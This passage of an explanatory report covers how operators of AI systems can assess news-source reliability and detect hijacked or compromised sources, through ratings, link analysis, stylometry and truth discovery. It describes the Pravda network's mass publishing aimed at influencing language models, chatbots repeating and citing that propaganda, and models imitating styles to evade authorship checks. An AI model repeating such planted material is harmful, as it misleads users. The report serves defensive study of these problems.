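In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. When users asked for an overview of a subject, SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. The researchers suggest that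 the research tools may rely on databases that are not updated regularly.

An AI system can cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three older chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in a little over 60% of those. DeepSeek used a retracted paper in only one answer, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

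Models without web access do much worse. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake. In about 49,000 readable answers about full articles, they falsely claimed a retraction 55 times. Three of these articles turned out to be retracted and had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models recognised them in eight of nine attempts.

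A label in the text therefore seems to help much more than what the model learned in training. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested this with European Union laws. When a law contains a mistake, the EU publishes a separate notice called a corrigendum. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, which the corrigendum changed to two. Gracia looked for 2,082 such errors in a public collection of legal texts for training and found 95.5% still uncorrected.

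Gracia then showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each version had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the answer almost obvious, so the result shows only that these models can use a clear correction notice. The rest of the study should be read with some caution because a single AI model made nearly all the judgements, six of the study's quality checks failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools.

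*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that operators could use to test a system for this fault. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines it as

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited without warning}}{\text{citations that support a claim}}$$

where the numerator excludes papers that the system mentions only as history. An answer that supports its claims with ten papers, two of them retracted and unflagged, would score 0.8. An operator could calculate the same score for withdrawn news stories, but would first have to compile the list of withdrawals, because news has no equivalent of Retraction Watch.

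### NewsGuard's ratings

Instead of counting corrections, an operator can buy ratings from people who judge a whole site. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, last updated in April 2026, which add up to 100 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
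| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names authors and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. To pass the corrections criterion, an established site normally has to publish at least one correction a year and describe the error clearly. A written policy alone is not enough. Sites that repeatedly delete errors or edit them away without a notice can fail.

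These rules avoid the problem in the correction-rate example, because an outlet that stops correcting its errors eventually loses points. But the criterion allows 12 months without a correction, so a new owner who stopped publishing corrections the day after the last one could still meet that part of the test for almost a year.

The weights also limit how far a score can fall. Suppose a site with 100 points begins to publish many false stories but is honest about its owner, advertising and authors. It loses 22 points for false content, and NewsGuard may also fail it on responsible reporting for the same reason. If so, its score would drop to 60, which is labeled "Credible with Exceptions". It would fall to 47.5, labeled "Proceed with Caution", only if it also failed on corrections.

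### How long a rating takes to change

NewsGuard says it updates its ratings "periodically". News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work?* (2019) gave the interval as three months, or less after an event such as a change of ownership. The review process is fair to publishers but takes time, because it involves an analyst, a request for comment if the site may fail a criterion, and approval by at least one senior editor and NewsGuard's chief executives.

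If reviews take place every 90 days and a compromise starts at a random moment, the next review will be 45 days away on average. A compromise that lasts 30 days has about a 1-in-3 chance of overlapping with a review, and one that lasts a day has about a 1-in-90 chance. Even if they overlap, the analyst would still have to notice the false content.

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, audited NewsGuard's whole database and found that ratings had been fairly stable since 2022. The audit covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025). Slides from a conference talk on the audit, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), describe changes as rare and give an average of two years, apparently the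 time between changes to a site's score. Analysts may review sites more often without changing the score.

Stable ratings help researchers compare one year with another, but they are weak evidence that a compromise would show up in the ratings. A rating can stay the same because the site hasn't changed or because nobody has reviewed it recently. The average across all sites is even less informative. If attackers took over 10 of 11,000 sites and NewsGuard immediately cut each score from 95 to 20, the average would fall by less than 0.1 points.

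A list of false claims may help detect a compromised source sooner than a rating would. NewsGuard's *FAQ* describes a machine-readable feed of false claims, separate from its ratings, that staff update continuously. The feed could supply some of the outside evidence needed to count a source's uncorrected errors.

### The case against a single cut-off

Lühring and colleagues warn against dividing sites into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". NewsGuard used to show a green mark for scores of 60 or more and a red one for lower scores, but it now displays the number, according to its *Note to Users*. With a cut-off at 60, a site that falls from 100 to 60 keeps its green mark. If it then stops naming its authors, it loses five more points and gets a red mark, although this change is much less serious than the earlier fall.

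The cut-off can also distort research. According to the conference slides, an apparent jump after 2020 in links from American Republicans to "untrustworthy" sites can depend on which version of the database researchers use. The results were stable when the researchers used the full scores. An AI system that weights sources in proportion to their scores would likewise avoid abrupt changes in weight when a score moves by a few points, but it would be just as slow to react to a hack.

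### Critics of the ratings

The main political complaint about NewsGuard is that it favours traditional newspapers and is biased against conservative outlets. InfluenceWatch reports that several critics on the right have said this and that NewsGuard denies it. Lühring told Complexity Science Hub that such a bias seemed unlikely. She thinks conservative sites in the United States score lower because many small partisan ones lack editorial standards and transparency. Her team checked sites in three countries by hand and found that NewsGuard had missed almost none with substantial traffic, and that the missing sites did not lean systematically to either side.

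This is a good answer to the charge that NewsGuard selects sites unfairly, but a weaker one to the charge that it scores them unfairly, because the team acknowledges in its slides that outsiders can't reproduce or validate the ratings. Complexity Science Hub also cites an earlier study in which NewsGuard's ratings agreed with those of other raters. That agreement makes it less likely that NewsGuard's judgements are eccentric, but raters with similar training might share the same bias.

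NewsGuard also acknowledges that all-or-nothing points can make scores less precise, but argues that partial credit is not feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. It accepts as a weakness that a professional outlet in a dangerous country may lose five points for withholding reporters' names for their safety. Publishers can comment before a rating appears and have a complaint published afterwards. By NewsGuard's own count, more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices as a result of the process.

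### Estimating reliability from links

Human raters can't cover every site, so researchers have tried to estimate reliability from the links between sites. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, collected links among about 17,000 English-language news sites from 103 million articles. Their most successful methods included one that treats a site as more reliable when reliable sites link to it:

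$$\rho(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s', s)\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the estimated reliability of site $s$. The starting value $r(s)$ is 1 for sites already known to be reliable, −1 for sites known to be unreliable and 0 for the rest. $P(s', s)$ is the share of site $s'$'s links that lead to $s$, and $\gamma$ reduces the influence of distant sites. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4 and only two sites link to an unknown one. The first is a newspaper known to be reliable, and 5% of its links lead to the unknown site. The second is known to be unreliable, and 20% of its links lead there. If no sites link to those two, the unknown site's estimate is $0.4 \times (0.05 - 0.20) = -0.06$, which counts as unreliable.

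When the program already had reliable or unreliable labels for 85 sites, its estimates for them had a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores, where 1 would mean the same order. Without those labels, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for PageRank. In a larger test, the best method classified 83% of 2,117 sites correctly, while calling every site reliable would have been correct for 77%. The method therefore gives a reasonable first guess for a site that nobody has rated.

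Like PageRank, the method would react slowly to a takeover. Burdisso and colleagues combined links from each August from 2019 to 2022, so a site hijacked in July 2022 would have kept most of its earlier standing. Using only the latest month's links would shorten the delay, but the estimate would still not fall until other publishers noticed the takeover and stopped linking to the site.

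## Changes in writing style and publishing pattern

When a stranger takes over a news site, its output may look different before anyone finds an error in it. The new operator may publish at different hours, cover different subjects or write in a different style. Software can detect such changes within days without checking whether any claim is true, but it needs a record of what is normal for the site.

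### A profile of normal behaviour

A *behavioural profile* is a statistical description of a source's past output. For a newspaper, it can include the language, topics, reporters' names, sites that articles link to, hours of publication and number of articles a day. It can also include features of writing style, such as average sentence length and the frequency of *function words* like "the", "of" and "but". Writers use these words mostly without thinking, and how often they appear depends less on the subject than it does for a word like "election".

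Even simple measures would have flagged some of the takeovers described earlier. Most of the false emails from the English-language Kyiv Independent contained Russian text, and the revived Ashland Daily Tidings had an entirely new staff. One byline at the revived Clayton County Register had some 30,000 articles, which would take a person writing ten a day more than eight years.

### Burrows's Delta

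Burrows's Delta, published in 2002, is one of the most widely used measures of style. It compares how often two texts use the same common words. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give the standard formula:

$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i^{A} - z_i^{B}\right|$$

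Here $p_i$ is the share of a text's words that are word $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that share across a large collection of texts. Delta is the average difference between the standardised frequencies $z_i$ over $n$ words.

Suppose "the" normally makes up 6% of the words in news articles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If it makes up 6.1% of a source's old articles and 5.9% of its new ones, the standardised frequencies are 0.2 and −0.2, which differ by 0.4. If the difference is 1.1 for "of" and 0.3 for "but", then

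$$\Delta = \frac{0.4 + 1.1 + 0.3}{3} = 0.6$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to words whose frequency hardly varies from text to text. The sum also shows which words contributed most to the result. Here "of" accounts for 61% of the sum, so an editor could look at how the new articles use that word. Pronin and Kazartsev note that most modern systems for identifying authors use machine learning instead, but Delta is easier to interpret. In practice, Delta needs far more than three words. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) used the 150 most frequent words when it adapted Delta to check whether a text was by its supposed author.

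*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) explains that Delta is 0 when two texts have the same frequencies but has no upper limit. A value of 0.6 therefore means little until the operator knows what is normal for the source. Suppose the operator has 200 weeks of articles from before any suspected change. The software compares each week's articles with those from the other 199 and gets a Delta above 0.5 for only two weeks. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, a new week with a Delta of 0.6 raises an alert. The operator can expect a false alert from this source about once every two years, but 300 such sources would produce about three a week.

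The operator can estimate false alarms from the source's own past texts, but also needs texts by other people to estimate how many impostors would go unnoticed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) sets a threshold this way for product reviews of about 700 words, measuring style with a neural network instead of Delta. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two reviews by different people, and the best threshold was 0.26. A newspaper is harder to profile because dozens of people write for it.

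Very short texts don't contain enough words for Delta. In a 30-word tweet, using "the" one more time raises its share by 3.3 percentage points, or almost seven standard deviations in the example above. Researchers studying hijacked social media accounts have therefore looked mainly at publishing habits.

### COMPA and hijacked Twitter accounts

Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) described COMPA, which they believed was the first system designed to find hijacked accounts by changes in their behaviour. For each message, it recorded the hour, sending application, language, topic, linked sites and mentioned users. On Facebook, it also recorded whether the account was contacting people in its own area.

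COMPA gave each feature of a new message a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual). Suppose an account has posted 12 messages in English and 9 in German. A new message in English scores 0 for language, and one in Russian scores 1. A message in German scores $1 - 9/21 \approx 0.57$, because German is the less common of the account's two languages. COMPA then took a weighted sum of the scores. On Twitter, the sending application had the most weight, and language and topic had much less.

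COMPA looked for groups of similar messages sent within an hour in which many messages were out of character for their senders. One unusual message was not enough to raise an alarm, because ordinary users often try a new application or post at an odd hour. In 1.4 billion tweets from 2011, COMPA flagged 343,229 accounts, and the researchers judged 3.6% of them to be false alarms.

It is harder to tell how many hijacked accounts COMPA missed. In one small check, the researchers examined 79 tweets with links on security blacklists and attributed 41 to hijacked accounts. Thirty-three of those 41 (80%) were out of character for the account. Another seven were not, but COMPA could have found them through their similarity to the rest.

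This version could not detect one false message from one account, as in the AP hijack. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) therefore applied the profiles directly to well-known accounts, without grouping messages. The researchers tested the latest 100 tweets from each of 78 accounts. COMPA flagged no tweets from AP, Reuters or The New York Times, but 47 from The Guardian. The researchers suspected that several people with different habits ran The Guardian's account. Among randomly chosen users, COMPA flagged 4% of messages, which the researchers considered far too many for practical use.

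Even a perfect result on 100 tweets is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. For an account that posts 50 times a day, that could mean one or two false alarms daily.

COMPA flagged the hijacks of the AP, Fox News Politics, Skype and Yahoo News accounts. But the researchers had used these four cases to set the threshold, so the detections aren't an independent test. The false AP tweet was in English and appeared at a normal hour. However, the hackers posted it through Twitter's website, while AP's staff usually used the SocialFlow application. It also lacked the link that AP almost always included.

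In July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve strange messages, and news sites reported that hackers had taken over its account. COMPA detected only one difference from the account's normal behaviour, that the messages mentioned no other users, and raised no alarm. Three days later Chipotle admitted that it had faked the attack for publicity. COMPA's result was correct because nobody had hijacked the account, but it would also miss an employee who posted false news with the usual application at the usual hour.

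An AI system that reads a newspaper's website can't normally see which application or computer an editor used. The newspaper and its mailing service can see this, along with the location of each login, so they are better able to stop a hijack before the false item goes out.

### Later research on changes of behaviour

COMPA is more than ten years old, and Twitter has changed a great deal since. *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis* (Seyler, Li and Zhai, 2018) reports promising results in detecting hijacked accounts from their language alone, using a collection of 129 million tweets.

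*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) measures how much accounts' behavior changes over time. It turns each account's history into a string of letters that stand for actions such as posting, replying and sharing, then cuts the string into segments and measures how much they differ. Genuine users changed moderately. Some automated accounts hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had given them a new purpose.

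In detecting automated accounts, the method had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer, an established tool that uses far more information. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Across 32 influence campaigns, the method averaged 0.88, while the best of three older methods averaged 0.76.

These tests did not include hijacked news accounts. Large shares of the test accounts were automated or part of a campaign, while hijacked accounts are much rarer. If 1 account in 1,000 were hijacked, and a detector caught 86% of hijacks but wrongly flagged 10% of other accounts, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts would be correct.

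### Machine-written text as a warning

A revived site run for advertising money often produces large amounts of cheap text. Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, compared real local news with "pink slime", mass-produced articles that imitate it. The pink-slime articles averaged 9 sentences, compared with 23 for the real ones, and had a smaller vocabulary, though part of that gap may come from their length, since the measure tends to be lower for short texts. The pink-slime articles were also far more repetitive. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 76% of the pink-slime sample but only 10% of the local news.

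A detector trained on these articles had an F1 score of about 89%. Its score fell by up to 40 percentage points on pink-slime articles rewritten by language models, although retraining recovered part of the loss. A detector that once worked well may therefore miss articles from content mills that have started using language models.

Other detectors look for machine-written text in general. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. It classified 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was above 15% at two newspaper groups and below 1% at two others. At one outlet, the Argonaut, Pangram attributed every article by the supposed reporters to AI, and the researchers could find no information about any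 of the staff.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but other evidence supports the detector's low false-alarm rate. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release. A rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 98% of a sample that Pangram had labeled human-written and 78% of a sample that Pangram had labeled AI-generated.

For an operator, the most useful figure is the change in the share of a source's articles that are flagged as AI-generated. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a month and the detector normally flags 2% of them. If flagged articles were independent, the chance of ten or more in a month would be less than 1 in 20,000. But they are not independent, because one reporter who starts using a chatbot may account for all ten.

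AI-generated articles also appear to be less accurate. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles from each category by hand and found invented or incorrect claims in 41% of those labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the newspaper. But if the figures held for a newspaper that went from no AI-generated articles to half, the share of its articles with such errors would rise from 5% to 23%. A sudden increase in AI-generated articles is therefore a good reason to check more of a source's claims, even if its owner and staff are the same.

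### Models that imitate a style

A language model can also imitate another person's writing style, though not always well. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 people who wrote product reviews. Most did poorly. Gemini came closest, but it copied many phrases and whole sentences from the examples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) had also found that models struggled to imitate ordinary writers from a few samples.

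News may be easier to imitate than some other kinds of writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier research in which models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts. They also describe conflicting evidence on whether imitations can fool programs that check authorship. Zeng and Nini found that such programs still recognised simple imitations by GPT-4o, while Alperin and colleagues reported that more deliberate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. None of this work measured whether a model could imitate a whole newspaper's style well enough to evade a detector based on that newspaper's archive.

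Fake-news detectors can also depend on a story's style. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines how language models used as detectors go wrong when someone rewrites an article in the style of a well-known publisher.

A change in style is stronger evidence that a site is compromised than an unchanged style is that it is sound. Suppose a style monitor raises an alarm in 80% of weeks when a crude intruder controls a site and in 1% of normal weeks. If all intruders were crude, an alarm would multiply the odds of a compromise by 80, and a week without one would divide them by about 5. If half of the intruders imitated the source perfectly, an alarm would still multiply the odds by about 40, but a week without one would reduce them by only about 40%. An operator who treated a familiar style as proof that a source is sound would miss the intruders who imitate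 it well.

### Innocent causes of a change

Most changes in a newspaper's style have causes other than an attack. For example, after a website redesign, a crawler may start saving the menu along with each article, which changes the word frequencies even though the reporters write as before. The operator can check for this by downloading some old articles again. If their text has changed in the same way, the redesign probably caused the change.

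A newspaper's style can change because it has hired new staff. Comparing each reporter's writing with their own earlier work can help show whether this is the cause. If the long-serving reporters write as before and only the new names differ, new hires are the likely explanation. The same comparison can expose false bylines, such as those at the revived Unofficial Apple Weblog, if the writers' real work is still available.

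Breaking news changes several features at once. On the night of an earthquake, a newspaper may publish five times as many items as usual, most of them short, at hours when its site is normally quiet. An alarm based on volume and time would go off just when users most need the news. The newspaper's use of function words should change less, although it may differ between short bulletins and long articles.

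A newspaper that begins to publish translations needs a separate profile for each language, because each language has different common words. Translation seems less likely to set off a detector of machine-written text. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation was far more likely to hide AI writing than to make human writing look AI-written.

A publisher may also have permission to use AI tools or have bought a licence for one. Outsiders often can't tell whether it has. Of 200 newspapers with flagged articles, Russell and colleagues found 12 with a public policy that allowed AI, 2 with one that prohibited it and 186 with no public policy. The operator may have to ask the publisher, using contact details from before the change.

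The software should start a new profile only after the operator has found an innocent explanation for the change. If it did so automatically, the profile would come to match an intruder who stayed for a few months, and the return of the real staff might set off the alarm.

### What a change of style can reveal

Profiles are best at finding crude hijacks and revived sites that operate as content mills. A message in the wrong language, a new set of reporters or a sudden flood of short articles can be obvious on the first day, long before an accuracy record includes enough checked claims to show a problem. Sites like the revived Tidings may be harder to identify from their prose because they reword real local journalism, but their bylines and publishing volume can still expose them.

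A single planted article is much easier to miss. Suppose a newspaper publishes 150 articles of equal length in a week, and an intruder adds one in which a common word is three standard deviations from its usual frequency. The weekly average for that word moves by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Checking every article separately avoids this dilution, but short articles vary so much that many genuine ones would also look unusual.

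An insider would probably not stand out either, and a small edit to a real story is even harder to detect. If someone changes "12 deaths" to "120 deaths" in an old report, the function words, sentence lengths and links stay the same, and the Delta between the two versions is 0.

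## Comparing sources with one another

An intruder who changes "12 deaths" to "120 deaths" in an old report leaves its style intact, but the report now contradicts other accounts of the same accident. A lack of *corroboration*, which is support for a claim from sources that learned of it independently, can expose such an edit. The operator can tell from other publishers' reports that something is wrong without knowing the true number of deaths, as long as those publishers didn't copy the altered figure.

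### Weighing claims and sources together

The simplest way to compare sources is to let them vote, but a vote gives a careless website as much weight as a careful newspaper. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe methods that estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of their claims at the same time. Researchers usually call this *truth discovery*, though *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) lists "information corroboration" among its other names and TruthFinder among the early programs. A simple version works as follows:

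1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Score each claim by dividing the total weight of the sources that make it by the total weight of all sources that report on the matter.
3. Set each source's new weight to the average score of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights hardly change.

Suppose four sources with equal weights report on four matters, and an attacker has just taken over source D:

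| Matter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a train crash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Central bank's interest rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Company's new chief executive | Silva | Silva | no report | Costa |
| Month a bridge will open | June | no report | no report | July |

In the first round, "12 deaths" scores 3/4 and "120 deaths" scores 1/4. The two dates for the bridge are tied at 1/2. D's new weight is the average of 1/4, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, which is 0.33. The weights then move apart:

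| Weight after | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Round 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Round 3 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

A vote on the bridge would still be tied, but with the weights from round 3, June scores 0.89. The program used A's agreement with B and C on other matters to decide a question on which B and C published nothing. The survey also gives an example in which a claim from one source beats a claim from two because the single source did better on other questions.

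Old evidence can hide the takeover, as it does in a lifetime accuracy score. If the four sources had also agreed on 96 earlier matters, D's weight after the first round would be 0.97 and A's 0.99, so June would score just over 50%. Most methods in the survey assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything it reports. An operator who wants to detect a change should therefore run the program separately on each week's claims and look for a source whose weight suddenly falls.

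Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, ran a more elaborate version at Google on 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages, and estimated the accuracy of about 5.6 million websites. The software made far more mistakes than the websites did, so their model estimated extraction errors and website errors separately. Otherwise, it could have underestimated a website's accuracy because the software had misread its pages.

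The accuracy scores had almost no relation to PageRank. The researchers examined 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Accuracy scores could therefore help with a lapsed domain that still has its old links. The study used simple facts, such as a person's nationality, and did not test breaking news or a site that had changed hands.

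### Why independence matters so much

Suppose three newspapers each get 2% of their claims wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same matter with probability

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008$$

or 8 times in a million. If all three reprint one news agency's report without checking it, and the agency is wrong 2% of the time, they will all be wrong together 2 times in 100. That is 2,500 times as often, although a reader sees three newspapers in agreement in both cases.

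Copying can also change which side of a disagreement is more likely to be right. In the basic model that Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues started from, a source with accuracy $A$ gives the true answer with probability $A$ and each of $n$ possible false answers with probability $(1-A)/n$. Suppose there are ten possible false answers, and three websites with an accuracy of 80% give the same answer while a newspaper with an accuracy of 98% gives a different one. If the websites worked independently, the odds are about 131 to 1 in their favour. If two of them copied the third, the three count as one source, and the odds are about 12 to 1 in the newspaper's favour.

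*Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery* (2018) states the general rule that if the operator knows how often each source is right and wrong, there is a best way to combine their claims, but only if the sources make those claims independently. Even reporters who never copy each other can fail this condition. If a police spokesman gives the wrong number of deaths at a press conference, every reporter in the room may publish it.

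### How to detect copying

Two accurate newspapers will agree most of the time even if neither has ever read the other. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying, as teachers know from marking multiple-choice tests. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a formula. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a source gets a claim wrong, $n$ the number of equally likely false answers, and $c$ the share of a copier's claims that it copies. The probability that two sources give the same false answer is

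$$\text{independent: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}, \qquad \text{copying: } c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

If each source has an error rate of 2%, each question has ten possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its claims, the probability that two sources give the same false answer is 0.00004 when they are independent and about 0.016 when one copies the other. A shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared correct claim multiplies them by only 1.016, so about 370 of them provide as much evidence as one shared error. A disagreement divides the odds by 5.

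In the researchers' example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five, but two others have copied a source that makes several mistakes. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. A program that recognises and ignores the copies gets four right, and it gets all five right if it also considers the sources' accuracy.

The formula assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake is easy to make, such as confusing two politicians with the same surname. The formula also requires knowing which claims are false. Since the operator doesn't know this in advance, the program has to estimate both which claims are true and which sources copied, and keep revising the two estimates together.

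Shared wording can reveal copying before anyone knows whether the claims are true. Software can look for long runs of identical words, but it should ignore quotations and official statements, which independent reporters also reproduce exactly. This test can miss copied articles that have been reworded. The operators of the revived Ashland Daily Tidings apparently used software to reword other newsrooms' articles, and a language model can do the same. A wrong date or a misspelt name may survive the rewording and still reveal the copying.

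The order of publication helps to show who copied whom, but it can mislead, as Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) warn in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. An independent source that is slow to update looks like a copier, while a copier that updates only occasionally may look independent. If a source copies its coverage of national politics but does its own local reporting, its accuracy may differ between the two, which is a clue that it is the copier.

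*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that its methods can check thousands of sources in seconds on a single server. That would be enough for most news systems, but Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues still considered copy detection an unsolved problem for billions of web pages.

### When the copied source is a news agency

Li, Gao and colleagues point out that detecting copying by looking for shared mistakes becomes ineffective when many outlets copy from a very accurate source, because there are few mistakes to share. If an agency gets 2% of its claims wrong, two newspapers that reprint the same 500 claims will share about ten errors, which is strong evidence of copying. If the agency gets only 0.1% wrong, they will probably share one error or none. A program could then treat the newspapers as independent until a hacker plants a false story at the agency and both publish it.

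Truth discovery can make things worse when many sources repeat the same false story. Suppose ten newspapers reprint the story and one sends a reporter, who finds it is untrue. If all eleven start with equal weights, the false story scores 10/11 and the correction 1/11. In the next round, the program lowers the weight of the newspaper that did its own reporting and raises the weights of the ten that reprinted the story. To avoid this, it needs to detect that the ten reports have a single origin and count them once.

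The most reliable clue that articles share a source is often the credit line, such as "avec AFP" in French newspapers. Operators can also record which outlets subscribe to which agencies. That record would have helped with the false PAP dispatch about mobilisation if subscribers had published it before the agency withdrew it. An operator who counted the subscribers as one source would still have needed confirmation from elsewhere, such as the defence ministry or another agency's own reporters.

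News services can spread honest mistakes in the same way. In August 2008, a premature obituary of Apple founder Steve Jobs reached thousands of corporate clients before its publisher retracted it, according to Berti-Equille and colleagues. They also mention a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt for a second time, which made the airline's shares fall sharply.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

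Propagandists can make a story look corroborated by publishing it on many sites, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network does. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how developers trained a language model, says that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed this network of more than 190 websites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to influence language models than to reach human readers, a tactic researchers call *LLM grooming*. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data.

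NewsGuard published the first well-known audit in early 2025. It found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that all ten did so at least sometimes, and that seven cited specific articles from the network.

The citations are good evidence that some chatbots' searches had found the network's pages. The repeated claims are weaker evidence of the network's influence, because much of its material comes from elsewhere. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an experiment in which a journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT about Russian agents and propagandists in Estonia. ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, which the article describes as the network's main source. Blocking the network's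 websites would not have affected those answers. Neither the citations nor the repeated claims show that the network's articles changed what a model learned in training, since a chatbot with web search can find the articles when it answers.

A 2026 investigation by NDR, a German public broadcaster, found a much lower rate, with chatbots citing the network in only 2 of 30 answers, according to Volný. With such a small sample, the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because NDR counted citations, while NewsGuard counted repeated claims for its headline figure. The NDR journalists warned that the network also spreads its material through Wikipedia, which a count of direct citations would miss.

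Other recent studies cover Russian propaganda more generally. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. The questions concerned claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions that is separate from the Pravda network. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders also found that chatbots were using content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

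24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that Claude supplied almost 10% of the click-throughs to the News Pravda site in the last three months of 2025. Claude may have cited the site only rarely, because a few clicks can be a large share of a little-read site's traffic.

These findings show that chatbots sometimes repeat and cite such material, but the rate depends heavily on the questions asked. They do not show how much the number of copies matters. Testing that would require an experiment in which the same false claim appears on one site in some trials and on a hundred in others.

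Truth discovery would be vulnerable to such a network if every site started with the same weight. If 20 propaganda sites made a false claim and 5 newspapers reported the true one, the false claim would start with a score of 80%. If the newspapers instead started with weights of 0.9 and the propaganda sites with 0.02, the true claim would start with about 92%. But these weights depend on how much the operator already trusts each site, so a newspaper that hackers had just taken over would also start with a high weight.

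### Search results that come from the same few pages

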